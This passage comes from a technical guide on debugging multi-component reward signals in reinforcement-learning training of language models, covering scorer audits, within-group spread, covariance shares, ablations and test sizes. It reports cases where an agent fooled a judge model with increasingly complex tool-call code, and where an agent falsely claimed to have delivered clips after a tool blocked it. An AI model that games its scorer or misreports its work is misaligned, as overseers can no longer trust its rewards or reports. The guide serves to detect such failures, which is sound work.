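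Scorers also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. Most of these were written in an unexpected language, format or notation, so the hand-made set should include correct answers in several forms.

Planted errors test only for failures that somebody has thought of. *Gaia2* (2026) tests its scorer by altering correct action sequences, but during training an agent exploited a different weakness in an early version. The agent put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the language model judging those calls to accept wrong actions. Scorers can also get worse as the model improves. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of wrong answers a scorer rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Trainers should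 therefore repeat these tests on fresh rollouts during training.

### Log the spread as well as the mean

During training, the trainer should log each component's mean, its average within-group spread and the fraction of all-fail groups. Spread over the whole batch can be misleading. If every rollout scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, the standard deviation is 0.5 over the batch but 0 within every group, so the component provides no learning signal.

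| Mean | Within-group spread | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At its minimum | Zero | Broken scorer, or a task beyond the model |
| At its maximum | Zero | Saturation, or a scorer that accepts everything |
| In between | Zero | Scores differ only between prompts |
| Flat | Large | Noise, or other components pulling the opposite way |
| Rising | Large | The model is learning whatever the scorer measures |

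verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), the documentation for a tool that trains image-generating models, treats it as a warning sign when more than half of groups have no spread in total reward. A falling average spread usually gives an earlier warning. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) tracks the complementary figure, the share of prompts whose groups do vary. Both measures are more informative when the trainer computes them for each component.

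Zero within-group spread shows that a component gives the model nothing to learn from, but it isn't as unambiguous as Amazon says, because either a broken scorer or an impossible task can cause it. Running a known-correct program through the live scorer can tell the two apart. The trainer should also measure spread over enough rollouts. If a model passes 2% of the time, a single group of eight rollouts would have zero spread in correctness about 85% of the time, but 32 such groups would all have zero spread only about 0.6% of the time.

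The fraction of all-fail groups shows how often minor components can determine the update. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, this fraction rose to 100% in the two collapsing runs that logged it and fell to about 25% in healthy ones. Those runs logged only batch averages of the prediction reward, so how much it contributed to the spread in rewards is unknown.

### Measure each component's share of the signal

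A component's share of the signal in a group is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_k r_k,\ R)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

where $R$ is the total reward and both statistics are over the group's rollouts. The shares sum to one because the weighted components add up to $R$, so their covariances with $R$ add up to the covariance of $R$ with itself, which is its variance. Under GRPO, the mean squared advantage in any group that varies is 1, and each share is the part of that 1 which comes from the component.

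Take a group from the ask-before-coding task in which one rollout asks and fails, one asks and passes, and two guess and fail:

| Rollout | Correctness | Asking | Guessing penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, fails | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Asks, passes | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Guesses, fails | 0 | 0 | -0.4 | -0.4 |
| Guesses, fails | 0 | 0 | -0.4 | -0.4 |
| Covariance with total | 0.3125 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.6875 |
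| Share | 45% | 33% | 22% | 100% |
| Share if correctness is dead | 0% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The deviations from the mean are -0.25, 0.75, -0.25 and -0.25 for correctness, and 0.25, 1.25, -0.75 and -0.75 for the total. Their products sum to 1.25, and dividing by four gives a covariance of 0.3125. If the scorer breaks and correctness is always 0, the whole signal comes from asking and the guessing penalty. A trainer would see this immediately in a chart of the shares.

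A component's share includes its covariances with the other components. In the earlier example from Hu and colleagues, one reward's own variance is 91.1% of the total reward's variance, and its covariances with the other two rewards raise its share to 93.3%, leaving 3.3% for each of them. A share can be negative when components are negatively correlated.

Each component's share of the reward variance is noisy in small groups, so trainers should average the shares over many groups. Ichihara and colleagues note the same problem with a closely related measure, the correlation between a component and the advantage. A plain average over the groups whose rewards vary suits GRPO, because it gives each of those groups an update of similar strength. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it is better to sum the covariances across groups and divide by the sum of the variances. For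 GDPO, the shares should be calculated from the normalised components and their weighted sum instead of the raw values. It also helps to chart the groups in which every response fails separately, because correctness can have a good average share while contributing nothing in most groups.

A component can have a large share without being useful, because random numbers with the same spread would have a similar share on average. The split between overlapping components is also partly arbitrary. In the example, asking and guessing are exact opposites, so their shares of 33% and 22% follow from their weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Their combined share of 55%, for the choice between asking and guessing, is more meaningful.

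### An early-warning rule

Yu Wang, who ran the prediction-reward study, devised a rule that flags collapse when the model's outputs have become less varied, its prediction score is at least 0.95 and its rollouts are at least 95% of the maximum length. An agent in this state predicts almost perfectly but uses up its time without finishing the task.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule once to 14 others. It flagged all three that collapsed, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It also flagged one of the 11 that didn't collapse, though that run later scored slightly below its baseline. A drop in output variety would have been a poor warning sign on its own, because it also preceded one run's jump in success from 28% to 59%.

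Three collapses are too few to establish how reliable the rule is. A rule that caught only half of all collapses would still catch all three one time in eight. Two of the healthy runs had also helped motivate the rule, and Wang never applied it to five collapses that finished later. The rule also missed collapses that came from a separate training loss, in which rollouts didn't reach their maximum length. Trainers can look for the same pattern in other tasks, but they would need to set new thresholds.

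### Read transcripts sorted by the suspect component

Amazon recommends sorting transcripts by the suspect component's score rather than the total reward before reading them. In the ask-before-coding run, sorting by total reward would have put rollouts that asked at the top and those that guessed at the bottom, which looks sensible. Sorting by correctness would have shown that every program had the same score, and a trainer who found a working program among them would have had reason to suspect the scorer.

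Verma logs each rollout's queries, retrieved documents, component scores and type of failure. In a sample record, the agent searches for the capital of Burkina Faso and gives the right city, but in a full sentence, so the exact-match score is 0 and F1 is 0.31. Imprecise answers like this were the main type of failure in one set of test questions, while in another the main type was failure to retrieve obscure facts. A search bonus might help with retrieval failures but not with imprecise answers.

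Reading transcripts won't reveal errors that the reader can't recognise, and nobody can read more than a small sample.

### Remove, revive or shuffle a component

Amazon also recommends training without each component that supposedly matters. If nothing changes, the component wasn't contributing. The alternative is to repair a dead component and train again. If a result improves, training had not been optimising it before.

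The first inference fails when two components overlap. The table shows the advantages in the group above after removing the bonus for asking, the penalty for guessing, or both.

| Reward | Asks, fails | Asks, passes | Each failed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.30 | 1.51 | -0.90 |
| No bonus | -0.09 | 1.66 | -0.79 |
| No penalty | 0.08 | 1.61 | -0.84 |
| Neither | -0.58 | 1.73 | -0.58 |

If a trainer removes either component alone, a failed rollout that asked still gets a much higher advantage than a failed guess. Someone who tested only single removals might conclude that neither component matters. If the trainer removes both, failed rollouts that asked no longer have this edge over failed guesses. Trainers should therefore also test removing overlapping components together. They can recalculate the advantages from logged rollouts before paying for a new run, although this predicts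 only the next update, not where training will end up.

Removing a component can also make it look more useful than it is. In another part of the prediction-reward study, Wang trained an agent to write correct predictions through a separate loss instead of a reward. Success rose from 42.9% to 68.6%, but it averaged 78.8% when scrambled or random text replaced the correct predictions, so the extra training helped whatever its content. The equivalent test for a reward component is to shuffle its scores among the rollouts in each group, which keeps their mean and spread but breaks their link with behaviour. If the model learns just as well, what the component measures isn't helping.

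All of these comparisons need repeated runs, because two runs with the same reward can differ by several points.

### Measure results apart from the reward

A component can vary and make up a large share of the reward but still measure the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which faulty unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy differed by only 0.20. Verma's search agent earned more reward as its accuracy fell.

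Testing on new tasks alone doesn't solve this if the scorers used in the training reward also grade the results. In the English-to-Japanese experiment described earlier, Ichihara and colleagues also trained each starting model with MO-GRPO. On new text, GRPO had the higher sum of the two training rewards for all three models. But the judge, which played no part in training, preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the starting model's 77%, 89% and 69% of the time, compared with 66%, 53% and 36% for GRPO's.

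Behaviour needs its own measure as well. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two rollouts in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool blocked them. One agent admitted the error, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the task, so both received full reward from a scorer that checked only the final state. Charting the reward components could not show this difference, because none of them measured honesty. For the ask-before-coding model, a useful separate measure would be how many of the missing details its questions uncover.

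### Use a large enough test

At first, Verma chose between versions of the search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. The best version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, but 55.6% when Verma tested it on 500 questions. On 36 questions, that difference is four answers. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, so we should expect it to fall on retesting.

For a true accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about

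$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

which is 16.3 points for 36 questions, 9.8 for 100, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. Verma concludes that 500 questions can reveal a five-point gap between two versions. That is slightly too optimistic, because both scores are uncertain. If each version answers its own 500 questions, the margin on the difference is 6.2 points. Giving both versions the same questions helps, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 100 of 500, the margin is about 3.9 points.

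A larger test reduces only the error that comes from the choice of questions. We still wouldn't know whether a second training run would give the same result, and differences in how the test was run would remain. For example, Verma gives two conflicting averages for the best agent, 30.8% and 23.1%. With 500 questions in each of several datasets, chance would explain a gap of only about two points, so something else must have differed, such as the search tool or the way the program extracted answers.
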